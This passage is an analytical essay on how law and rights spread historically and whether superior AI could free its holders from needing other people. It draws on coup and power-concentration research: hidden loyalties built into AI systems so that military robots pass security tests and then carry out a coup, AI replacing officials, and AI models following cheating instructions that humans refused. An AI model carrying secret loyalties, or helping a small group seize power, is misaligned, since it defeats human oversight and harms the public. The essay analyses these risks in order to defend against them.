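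Still, these abilities helped enslaved people to revolt, escape and publish accounts of their lives, all of which eventually helped to end slavery. Masters would not have tried so hard to keep them from reading and testifying if speech had been useless to enslaved people. But masters also needed their slaves' labour, and outsiders could eventually defeat the masters. A holder of superior AI in the full sense would not need his neighbours' labour, and outsiders could not defeat him, so speech would help his neighbours mainly by changing his mind or dividing his allies.

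Powerless people might be worse off than animals in one respect. Farmers do not hate or fear their hens, but people with superior AI might remember their neighbours as recent rivals and fear what those neighbours would do if the AI ever failed.

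## How law first bound elites and later protected ordinary people

On one account of legal history, law began as a truce among people who could hurt each other, and only much later came to protect ordinary people. Medieval barons could punish a king or one another for mistreating them, while farm animals have never been able to punish people. If this account is right, it matters why the protection spread, because someone with superior AI might escape some of the pressures that earlier elites faced but not others.

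### A truce among the dangerous

Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast (2009), in *Violence and Social Orders*, call most societies of the past ten thousand years "natural states". In a typical natural state, no single organisation controls all the armed force. Several powerful people command armed followers, and each holds privileges, such as land, a trade monopoly or the right to run a court and keep the fees. Economists call the income from such privileges rents. Fighting reduces these rents, so the factions keep the peace most of the time, as North, Wallis and colleagues explain in a related paper. For example, a lord who collects tolls at a bridge loses them if an army burns it down.

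This is close to Hume's convention, except that only the powerful take part. The law of the early Franks, for example, set a much greater penalty for killing a lord than for killing a slave. A truce among lords can also help them dominate everyone else together, as Hart warned.

North, Wallis and Weingast think that a natural state can start opening its institutions to everyone only after it meets three "doorstep conditions":

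- Rule of law for elites: courts apply the same rules, without bias, to all members of the elite, or at least to all those of the same rank.
- Perpetually lived organisations: the state, churches and companies outlive the people who run them, so a new king has to honour the last king's agreements.
- Consolidated control of the military: one organisation controls all the armed forces, and credible rules limit how it may use them.

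English land law shows how the first condition develops. In 1100 Henry I promised that his tenants' heirs could inherit their land after paying a fair fee. For centuries afterwards, a lord's power still gave him an advantage in land disputes. England did not have rule of law for elite land until 1660, when Parliament abolished feudal tenures. Once all landowners had the same right, each had a selfish reason to object when the king unlawfully took someone else's land, because his own could be next.

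The third condition is dangerous without the other two. North, Wallis and Weingast expect that if a single faction takes over the military, the result will probably be a tyranny. They also expect the tyranny not to last, since groups that cannot protect themselves have no reason to believe the faction's promises. But those groups can bring it down only if they have enough power to act on their distrust.

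### Magna Carta

King John taxed the English barons heavily to pay for a failed war in France, and in 1215 they rebelled and seized London. They forced him to grant a charter promising not to imprison a free man or take his property except by the lawful judgment of his equals or the law of the land. The promise did little for villeins, the unfree peasants bound to a lord's manor, who made up much of the population.

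The barons won the first version of the charter by force of arms, and it allowed a committee of 25 barons to seize John's castles and lands if he broke its terms. Within three months the Pope had annulled it at John's request, and civil war followed. Later kings reissued the charter, most importantly in 1225, when Henry III did so in return for a tax. His need for money helped to preserve it.

The protection later spread, partly because of its wording. Elites had written the rule in general terms for their own use, which made it awkward to explain why it should not cover other people. A statute of 1354 promised due process to every man, whatever his "estate or condition", and villeinage gradually died out.

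### Why a ruler can abuse one group at a time

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the question of why a ruler would keep such promises as a problem of coordination among citizens. In his game, a ruler can abuse either of two groups, and each group then decides whether to challenge him. A group loses something by challenging him, and the challenge succeeds only if both groups join in.

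The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Weingast's. Groups A and B each have 8 sacks of grain, and the ruler takes 3 from B. A group loses 1 sack if it challenges him, and B recovers its grain only if both groups challenge him.

| | B puts up with it | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| A stands by | A has 8, B has 5 | A has 8, B has 4 |
| A challenges | A has 7, B has 5 | A has 7, B has 7 |

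Whatever B does, A ends up with one more sack if it stands by. B can predict this, so it puts up with the loss, and the ruler keeps 3 sacks that the two groups could have made him return. He does better by robbing one group at a time, because robbing both at once would give them a reason to unite. Each would then have 5 sacks if they gave in and 7 if they challenged him together.

A may behave differently if the situation recurs every year. Suppose that if A stands by now, the groups will never help each other again, and the ruler will take 3 sacks from each every year. If A helps, the ruler will leave both groups alone in future. Standing by then saves A 1 sack now but loses it 3 in every later year, so A should help if its discount factor is at least 0.25. But the ruler can keep A from helping by giving it one of the sacks he takes from B. A then has 9 sacks a year, more than it would have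 if the ruler robbed nobody, so it has no selfish reason to help, however patient it is.

The groups also have to agree on what counts as abuse, or neither will know when to expect the other's support. Weingast applies this to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s the Crown had moved against the Whigs, one of the country's two political parties, with the support of many Tories. James II then turned on the Tories, and leading men from both parties invited William of Orange to invade. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed royal abuses that both parties now rejected, such as raising taxes without Parliament's consent. If a later king did any of these things, each party could expect the other to resist him.

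People outside the agreement gained much less. In 1698 the same Parliament ended one company's monopoly on the English slave trade from Africa and let other English merchants join it. The enslaved Africans were in the position of group B, and many members of group A shared the profits.

If even a joint challenge would fail, neither a charter nor trust between the groups could help. After a joint challenge, B would have 4 sacks instead of 7, and A would still have 7, so both would do better by giving in. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) criticises social scientists who equate law with a stable government that can enforce its rules. The automated household could enforce rules on the whole valley without being bound by them.

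### Fear of revolution

The vote gave ordinary people a peaceful way to remove a government, which Magna Carta and the settlement of 1689 had not given most of them. Britain extended the vote in stages, and *Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022) gives the share of adult men who could vote after each reform. Women could not vote for Parliament until 1918, so until then the share of all adults who could vote was slightly less than half as large.

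| Reform | Adult men with the vote | All adults with the vote, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1832 | 11.8% | 6% |
| 1832 | 17.4% | 8% |
| 1867 | 33% | 16% |
| 1884 | about 55% | 26% |
| 1918 | nearly all | 75% |
| 1928 | nearly all | nearly all |

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites gave poorer men the vote mainly to avoid a revolution. The poor would have known that handouts, even if cheaper for elites, would stop once the threat of revolution passed. With the vote, they could secure payments in quiet years too.

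Suppose the poor can threaten revolution in only one year out of ten, and a revolution would bring each family 4 sacks of grain a year. The rich offer each family 10 sacks in any year when the threat is real. This averages 1 sack a year, so patient families would rather revolt, and the rich have to offer the vote instead. If the poor could threaten revolution in eight years out of ten, the same offer would average 8 sacks, and they would accept it. A permanently well-organised working class may therefore get welfare before democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party. If the poor could never threaten a revolution, the rich in this model would give them neither grain nor the vote.

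There is good evidence that fear of revolution contributed to reform in Britain. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots also preceded the 1867 reform. Between the two reforms, the Chartists built a huge movement for votes for all men, but it collapsed after a failed demonstration in 1848, and Parliament conceded nothing. Acemoglu and Robinson also argue that changing values cannot explain the timing, because Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe decades before most of the reforms.

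But historians disagree about how likely a British revolution was. Frightened elites can also respond with repression, as British governments did in the 1790s. And fear was not the only pressure. Aidt and Franck, in *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, found that the 1832 reform also had some popular support.

### Competition within the elite

Acemoglu and Robinson treat the elite as a single player. North, Wallis and Weingast object that elites are rarely united enough to decide anything together, including whether to share power. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) shows how this disunity could lead a majority of voters to extend the vote without any threat from people who lacked it.

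Here is a simplified version of their argument. A town has 100 voters, but only 40 of them ever change sides, so politicians compete for those 40 by giving each of them favours worth 3 sacks of grain, and the other 60 get nothing. The same money could build drains worth 1 sack to everybody, but a politician who promised drains would lose the 40. If the town extends the vote to 1,000 people, of whom 400 change sides, the same money would buy each of those 400 favours worth only 0.3 sacks. Drains would still be worth 1 sack to each person, so politicians would promise drains. The 60 original voters who used to get nothing would be better off, and they can see this before the vote is extended.

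Nineteenth-century British towns badly needed drains. In the 1830s life expectancy in the large provincial cities was only 29, and cholera could spread from poor districts to rich ones. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, clean water and paved roads. But poor relief fell from 2% of national output in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century. Lizzeri and Persico point out that this is not what one would expect if the rich were buying off the poor.

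The evidence on poor relief is not decisive, since the 1832 reform left the poorest people without a vote, and Acemoglu and Robinson note that taxes rose substantially after 1867. Basu and colleagues also think that better public services were a result of the wider vote, not the reason for it. They studied parliamentary votes on reform between 1830 and 1918 and found that members of both main parties were less willing to extend the vote if earnings in their constituencies were more unequal, presumably because wealthier voters had more to lose from redistribution. This is discouraging for a society in which a few people own all the powerful machines.

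Lizzeri and Persico's theory requires no threat, but it assumes that the elite shares a government and a water supply with everyone else. The automated household would have no politicians to discipline and could order its machines to build its own drains.

### Soldiers and taxes

Rulers have often made concessions when they needed something from their subjects, as Henry III did in 1225. In 1916 Britain began conscripting men, many of whom had no vote. Within months the government set up a conference on electoral reform, which recommended votes for nearly all men. Basu and colleagues found that MPs' overall records on reform explained almost 80% of the variation in their votes on it in June 1914, but only about half in June 1917. By 1917, many Conservatives who had opposed votes for all men supported them.

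The Act of 1918 reflected the exchange by lowering the voting age from 21 to 19 for men who had served in the war and taking the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years. But the government was also worried about strikes at home and the revolution in Russia, so it is hard to tell how much it was motivated by its need for soldiers and how much by fear of unrest.

### Britain's campaign against slavery

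Britain's abolition of its slave trade suggests that elites sometimes protect people for reasons other than fear or need. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52% of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies soon produced more than half of the world's sugar. Parliament still banned the trade in 1807. In 1833 it passed an act to free the slaves in most of the empire, and Britain spent decades pressing other countries to end the trade too.

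In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Kaufmann and Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade led to about 5,000 British deaths, most of them from disease, and cost an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. For comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of their output between 1975 and 1996 in aid that did not require the recipient to buy the donor's goods.

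Britain did lose lives and run naval patrols, but the economic estimate is less certain than it looks. The campaign itself and compensation to slave owners took only 0.14% of national income a year. The rest of the estimate is mostly higher sugar prices and business that Britain would supposedly have done otherwise. (The listed items also add up to 1.95%, and they match the published total only if lost exports to West Africa are excluded.) Still, even a much lower figure would be remarkable for a policy that mainly benefited foreigners.

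Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, rejects some writers' argument that slavery was becoming unprofitable and would have ended anyway. So do Kaufmann and Pape, who note that the slave economies kept growing after Britain left the trade. Many supporters of abolition knew that it could hurt them. In 1789, for example, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan found that naval patrols against the trade took up more than 14% of the fleet at their peak. They also found that ideology was the main influence on how members of Parliament voted on attempts to end the patrols.

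The slaves had some power, however. In 1791 slaves in what is now Haiti began a revolt that ended slavery there. Another large revolt broke out in Jamaica in 1831, less than two years before Parliament passed its act. The leading abolitionist in Parliament warned of civil war in the colonies if slavery continued. But fear of revolt does not explain abolition very well, because the planters had the most to fear and fought abolition the hardest. Kaufmann and Pape emphasise instead that white militias responded to the Jamaican revolt by killing hundreds of black people and burning churches, which disgusted the British public.

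Abolitionists also feared punishment. Many were Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the Church of England, who believed that God would punish the whole nation for slavery. In a sense, they thought the slaves had a protector more powerful than the British Empire. Someone with superior AI would have a similar reason for restraint if he held similar beliefs, but others could not rely on him to hold them.

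The campaign against slavery needed political power as well as conviction. After 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of voters, enough to decide which party governed. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that Britain would almost certainly not have made such large sacrifices if domestic politics had been less favourable. The slaves could not vote in British elections, but voters who took their side had power over the planters.

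The slaves also received much less than justice. Parliament paid £20 million to their owners and nothing to them, and made most of them go on working for the same owners as "apprentices" until 1838. LSE's *Liberated Africans after the slave trade* describes research by the historian Jake Subryan Richards on people whom naval patrols rescued from slave ships and officials then forced into bonded labour. The abolitionists were powerful enough to end slavery, but the freed people had little say in what replaced it.

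### Gowder on equality and mass support

Paul Gowder, an American legal scholar, disputes the idea that a truce among elites is a secure foundation for law. In *The Rule of Law in the Real World* (2016), he argues that the rule of law is valuable because it treats people as equals. It requires officials to use force only under public rules that do not single people out without reasons everyone could accept. He also thinks the rule of law lasts only if many ordinary people are ready to act together when officials break the rules. People are unlikely to take the risk of doing so for laws that treat them as inferiors, so the law needs a broad public commitment to equality.

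One of Gowder's main examples is ancient Athens. In 403 BC the democrats defeated a brutal oligarchy and swore an amnesty that protected most of its supporters. They largely kept to it, although they could have taken revenge. Gowder argues that ordinary Athenians saw the law as the basis of their own equal standing and did not want to weaken it. It is encouraging that the stronger side held back, but Athenian equality excluded women and slaves, and the democrats still had to live among the people they spared.

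Gowder's theory improves on Weingast's game by explaining why group A might help group B even when the ruler offers A a share of the grain. If A's members see B's members as equals, they may refuse the bribe. But a commitment to equality restrains a ruler only if the people who share it can stop him. If all hundred households were committed to equality but the automated household was not, their solidarity would not save the meadow.

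### Which causes depended on needing ordinary people

Fear of revolution and the need for soldiers and taxes protected ordinary people only because elites could not safely ignore them. These causes would weaken as machines took over fighting and work. The desire for better public services depends less on ordinary people's power, but it requires the rich to live under the same government and be exposed to the same diseases as everyone else.

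The truce among elites did not depend on ordinary people being strong. If several people held superior AI and could still hurt one another, they might write general rules to protect themselves, and other people might later benefit from the wording, as they did with Magna Carta. But most English people did not benefit from Magna Carta for centuries, and during much of that time their lords needed their labour.

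Of the reasons elites had for extending rights, moral conviction depended least on needing the people who received them. Women's suffrage may be another example. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute it mostly to changed attitudes, because the suffragettes' bombs and broken windows never threatened a revolution. The 1918 Act excluded women under 30, who had done much of women's work during the First World War, which weakens the claim that the vote was a reward for that work. The men in Parliament also had wives, sisters and daughters, whereas most slave traders had no family ties to the people they sold.

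In each of these cases, though, there were many people to persuade. Abolitionists could lose most of the aristocracy and still win by organising middle-class voters. If a single household held all the power in the valley, there would be only a handful of people to persuade, and nobody could outvote them if they refused.

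## Whether AI frees its holders from dependence on other people

Past elites needed soldiers, taxpayers and workers, which gave ordinary people some leverage over them. A person with superior AI might no longer need these people. He might also become too strong for others to stop even if they united, and too well protected for anyone to attack. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is better for some of these changes than for others. Economists can measure how much of the economy's income still goes to workers, but arguments about armies and coups rest mostly on forecasts.

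### Needing other people's work

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over society without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in one role after another. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that people influence economies and states deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence just by being needed, because an economy that runs on human work has to keep its workers alive, trained and reasonably willing. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because people have always had it.

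A government funded by taxes on wages has a selfish reason to want healthy, educated citizens with jobs. If most of its revenue came from the profits of AI, it would have little reason to care whether those citizens were represented. Political scientists have made a similar argument about states funded by oil, though they disagree about how strong the effect is. Kulveit and colleagues add that even the cruellest governments of the past relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. A government run by machines might be able to survive without meeting those needs.

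In the milder outcome they describe, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or state payments, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, machines outbid people for land and energy, so people struggle to afford necessities even though total output keeps growing. Either outcome can happen without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human supervisors loses business to one that doesn't, and young people stop training for jobs they expect to vanish, which gives employers another reason to automate those jobs.

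*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because data centres need building permits, electricity and a fairly peaceful country around them. Millions of people who lost their jobs to AI could still vote and block roads. The disruption AI causes might therefore slow its progress, at least in the early years, when people still have most of their leverage.

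Labour's share of income roughly indicates how far this has gone. Kulveit and colleagues put the American share at about 60% and say it has been remarkably stable for over a century. (Employees' pay and benefits alone come to about half, and the 60% figure is higher partly because it also counts some of what self-employed people earn.) *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on jobs so far as mixed. Studies of the whole economy find little change, but in industries exposed to AI, hiring for junior roles has fallen while senior employment has held steady or grown. Most of those studies predate AI that can carry out long tasks by itself.

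Owners who still pay half of the economy's income to employees still need them, but labour's share measures what workers are paid, which can differ a lot from how much others depend on them. The engineers who run a country's power grid earn a tiny fraction of its income but could halt most of its economy. Workers whom an employer badly needs may also earn little if they are easy to replace, as in Mohseni's model.

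AI's ability to work without help has changed much faster. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. In March 2025, METR found that this figure had been doubling roughly every seven months for six years and had reached about an hour on software tasks for the best models. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite a more recent example from computer security. In tests, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found serious flaws in all the major operating systems and web browsers and wrote working attacks on them, almost always without human guidance after the first prompt. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the general public.

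To live without anyone else's work, a person would need AI that succeeds almost every time and on many more kinds of task. If machines can do nine of the ten jobs that keep a hospital open, the owner still needs people for the tenth. These tests also cover only work done on a computer.

### Office workers, farmhands and owners

The economist Roger Myerson thinks the difference between computer work and other work matters politically. *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Myerson 2026) divides workers into two groups based on the COVID-19 pandemic. "Networkers" could do their jobs from home by exchanging text, data and images, while "caretakers" had to go out to nurse patients or mend pipes in person. Networkers seemed luckier then, but developers can, in principle, train an AI to do any job that consists of receiving and sending digital information.

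Earlier inventions mostly had the opposite effect. Motors replaced muscle, while electric communication made mental work more valuable by letting people manage things far away. Many more people took office jobs, and Myerson suggests that this large, literate middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI could push people back towards caretaking. It would also make administration cheaper, so larger organisations, directed by fewer people, could dominate the world.

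If he is right, the first holders of powerful AI will still need manual workers, unlike the automated household, whose machines plant and harvest. Those workers could in principle go on strike. But the first to lose their jobs would be the officials, lawyers and managers who now run large organisations and are well placed to notice when a leader breaks the rules. Capable robots would later threaten the caretakers' jobs too.

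In *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026), the economist Branko Milanović and the historian Nils Gilman ask who would own the machines. They discuss James Burnham's 1941 prediction that professional managers would displace capitalists. They argue that managers did rise, but by becoming capitalists themselves. About 3% of Americans are now in the top tenth of the population for both earnings from work and income from property. In Mexico, where the rich mostly don't work for a salary, the figure is under 1%.

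AI could split this American class. Its members would keep their investments, but many would lose the salaries that make up much of their income, and owning investments would not by itself give them control of a frontier AI system. So the group that no longer needs other people would probably be much smaller than today's rich, and many people who are now powerful would have good reason to oppose that group.

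Ownership also depends on other people. A shareholder in an AI company owns the machines only because courts, registrars and police treat him as the owner. Even if the machines did all his work, he would still need other people to enforce his ownership, unless the machines could do that too.

### Why rulers have needed helpers

Hume described rulers' dependence on helpers in his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*. He thought that even a despot rules by opinion, because the governed are always stronger than the few who govern them. A Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

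The people whose help a coup needs have sometimes refused to give it. When rebel troops occupied Berlin in March 1920 and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, civil servants would not carry out his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up within a week. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed in three days.

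Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, argue that advanced AI could end this dependence. They are concerned with systems that surpass the best human experts in skills useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. Such systems could help a small group, or even one person, in several ways:

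- Open loyalty: a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. He might get them adopted because rival countries are automating their armies too.
- Secret loyalty: the head of an AI company could order its existing AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Military robots could pass every security test and carry out a coup after the army had deployed them.
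- Exclusive access: a few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain power until they could stage a coup.

With such a workforce, Kapp could have kept the ministries open and the water running through the strike. Davidson and colleagues add that a new ruler could later replace even the people who had supported his coup, so that he would have no faction left to satisfy.

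Nobody has yet staged such a coup, so this is an argument about what would be possible. The experiments by Köbis and colleagues support one part of it on a small scale, since AI models carried out most instructions to cheat, which human agents usually refused. The suggested defences are mostly ways to keep several people's cooperation necessary. For instance, governments could buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and outsiders could audit models for hidden loyalties.

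The political scientist Seva Gunitsky is more doubtful that dictators can automate their helpers. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, which introduces an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier, Gunitsky (2026) explains that dictators face a choice between loyalty and competence. A brilliant general wins wars but could also lead a coup, so dictators often appoint mediocre people and govern badly as a result. A ruler could use AI to avoid this choice, either by watching his subordinates or by replacing them.

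Rulers who want to monitor their subordinates often need those same subordinates to run the monitoring. China tested a system called Zero Trust, which searched government databases for signs of corruption among officials. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that the system had flagged more than 8,000 officials and that several local governments had then switched it off.

A ruler who replaces his officials with AI avoids that problem but could create another. Gunitsky retells Stanisław Lem's fable of a mechanical king who trusts nobody and extends himself throughout his capital until he and his kingdom are a single machine. When he falls asleep, his own dreams plot against him. Similarly, a ruler who replaces his officials is safe only if the AI does what he wants.

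In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) also argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. One likely weakness is that frightened people hide what they think, so a system trained on their public behaviour learns little about who would join a revolt. Better surveillance of private life could reduce that weakness.

A small group could also take power without a coup. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, described one way this could happen in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Elections continue, and the candidate who offers voters the most generous payments wins. People accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile a few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else hears and believes. This is close to gentle usage, although people still vote. The voters could remove the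 oligarchs if they united, but they might never see a reason to, or might see one too late.

### The Forethought estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), which Forethought published in November, gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. Someone who thinks there is only a 60% chance of both would put the chance of reaching this outcome with both assumptions met at about 14%.

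nonplus listed the main routes by which a small group could take control and gave a probability for each. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Heads of government figure in most of the total. Routes led by AI companies add up to only about 8%, mainly because a government would probably notice a company gaining that much power and could step in.

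The figure rests largely on personal judgement. It combines direct guesses with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed guesses. Small changes in these inputs can greatly change the result. If a route has three stages and the plotters have a 50% chance of passing each one, their chance of success is 12.5%. If the chance at each stage is 60%, their chance of success is 21.6%. An equally careful forecaster might therefore arrive at half the figure, or double it.

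The ranking of the routes is more informative than the total, because anyone can check the reason for it. Governments already have armies, police and the power to tax, so they start closer to exit than a company does. The company has AI that its government may lack, which is why an alliance between them is so dangerous. But the government's advantage is a weaker reason for the ranking if a company's AI improves faster than officials can understand it, or if the company hides what it has.

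### Chips, staff and governments

Power is still spread fairly widely. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns as much as 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. Nearly six billion live in countries without free and fair elections, but even their rulers depend on many people.

Holders of AI still depend on other people in some ways. The most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which rely on printing machines sold by only one company, in the Netherlands. That company relies on specialised suppliers in several other countries. According to Sharp and colleagues, governments already use export controls to keep AI hardware from rivals, and only a few technology companies can afford to train the largest models. Those companies need investors and paying customers as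 well as chips.

Some of these dependencies constrain a ruler faster than others. If his guards refuse to shoot, they stop him immediately. If the chip factories refuse to supply him, his existing machines will probably run for several more years, and he can use that time to conquer or build a factory. Control of a power station gives more leverage, because without electricity the machines stop almost at once. So control of the chip supply can help prevent somebody from building up overwhelming AI, but it is much less useful against somebody who already has it.

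Employees can act faster. An engineer at an AI company may notice a secret loyalty in a model and report it, or refuse to help build it. But Davidson and colleagues think the danger of secret loyalties is greatest where leaders have replaced their staff with AI, since nobody would be able to notice them. Staff therefore offer the most protection before the company automates its own research.

Suppliers, staff and governments are a small part of humanity, and their leverage over a holder of AI helps everyone else only if they use it on everyone else's behalf. A government might restrain a company to protect its citizens, or to get control of the company's AI. In the second-largest route in the Forethought estimate, the government and the company are on the same side.

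### Open models and wide access

AI could also make ordinary people stronger. The economist Lionel Page suggests in *AI and democracy* (2026) that AI spreads knowledge cheaply and fairly equally. Citizens could use it to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. He also describes a bad scenario of total surveillance. Steven Feldstein writes in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) that AI makes repression faster and cheaper, but also helps activists to organise and makes it harder for autocrats to hide corruption.

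Sharp and colleagues analyse who would benefit from AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a person's behalf. They compare people by whether they can use an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. Strength in one of these respects can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, several weaker agents sometimes outperform one stronger agent, especially if they differ from each other, though adding copies of the same agent soon stops helping.

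Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take it back or see how people use it. But Sharp and colleagues point out that running one takes computing power and engineering skill, and rich organisations have far more of both. Using a model on the provider's computers is easier, but the provider controls access and can change the model. If the hundred households did all their planning with an AI that the automated household hosted, that household could cut them off whenever it liked. Wide access of this kind would make the hundred households both more productive and more dependent.

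The protection a good but inferior AI gives depends on the task. A competent AI is enough for checking a budget or filling in a benefits form, even if someone else has a better one. In a contest, only relative strength counts. Two sides in a lawsuit may each have a thousand times as much legal help as before, but the side with the better agents still has the advantage. Resisting an automated army is also a contest, so wide access to AI helps ordinary people most while courts, elections and newspapers still matter. It could help them keep those institutions by exposing an attempted takeover early, but it would not do much for people whose neighbour already had an army they could not match.

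Sharp and colleagues mention a proposal to treat access to AI agents as what Rawls called a primary good, something useful for almost any plan of life. Every citizen would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, but some could still have better ones, so the proposal would not by itself preserve rough equality of power.

### Whether a mortal owner gains his machines' advantages

An AI system that has no human owner and can copy itself and run indefinitely might be the strongest case of escape, because it may fall outside Rawls's conditions of rough equality and mutual need. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that such a system could still be a person in Rawls's political sense if it had a sense of justice and a conception of its own good, even if it felt nothing. They don't think any current system qualifies.

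They consider several responses and tentatively favour accepting such systems as persons while working out afresh what such different kinds of persons owe one another. A being that can be copied would not count as one individual in the way we do and would have different reasons to cooperate, so simply giving it human rights and duties would be hard to justify. On this view, the terms of justice have to change when Rawls's conditions fail, whereas Hume thought that justice lapsed altogether between the powerless creatures he imagined and their masters.

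A human who owns such systems gets only some of their advantages. He can send machines to ten thousand places, but he can't read all their reports himself. The more he delegates, the more he relies on the machines to do what he meant. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to supervise it closely, and they warn that power could pass to the AI systems themselves and leave their owners with little.

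He could also still be killed. Machine guards solve Hart's problem that even the strongest must sleep, but they may not stop a poisoner in the kitchen or a programmer who has secretly made the guards obey someone else. His risk also depends on who would command the machines after his death. If control passed to his son, the son would have a motive to kill him. If the machines would then obey nobody, his family would gain less from a plot, but he could not pass control on to them.

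An owner could order his machines to follow his written wishes for ever, which would give him something like an AI system's persistence after his death. This could be worse for the neighbours than an heir, because an heir might be persuaded to give back a meadow, whereas a dead owner can't change his instructions.

So the owner now depends on machines and a few insiders instead of on many people. He is less secure than an immortal machine would be, but his weaknesses give the public little leverage, because a farmer in the valley cannot reprogram the guards or reach the kitchen. Those weaknesses matter mainly to people close to him and to rivals with their own AI.

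### Exit from the public and exit from other holders

People with superior AI would find it hardest to escape dependence on rivals who also have it. Suppose that five companies or states have AI of roughly the same strength, and that any one of them could defeat everyone without it. Each would still have to fear the other four, though not the public. The five would be approximately equal in power to one another, but not to everyone else. Hart's masters, who treated one another with consideration and their slaves with contempt, were in much the same position.

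A holder could also escape his rivals if his lead grew large enough. A short delay matters more when progress is faster. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every six months, a developer six months behind has systems that can handle tasks half as long as the leader's can. If the length doubles every three months, they can handle tasks only a quarter as long. That would be a serious disadvantage in research, but probably not a decisive one in war, where the rival also has factories and soldiers, and perhaps nuclear weapons.

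Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent. States that have them deter one another, but need not fear nuclear retaliation from countries without them. Yet the United States failed to win in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, partly because of the burden those wars placed on their own soldiers and citizens. An automated army would remove most of that burden, and the weaker country would lose an advantage that didn't depend on its own weapons.

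Competition among holders might still help the public. They could agree on general rules to protect themselves from one another, as English landowners did, and others might later claim the protection of those rules. A holder might also look for allies among the public but, as in Thompson's model, rivals compete only for people who are useful to them. Voters would remain useful as long as elections decided who controlled an army or a budget, so a public facing several holders of AI would gain most from keeping those powers with elected officials.
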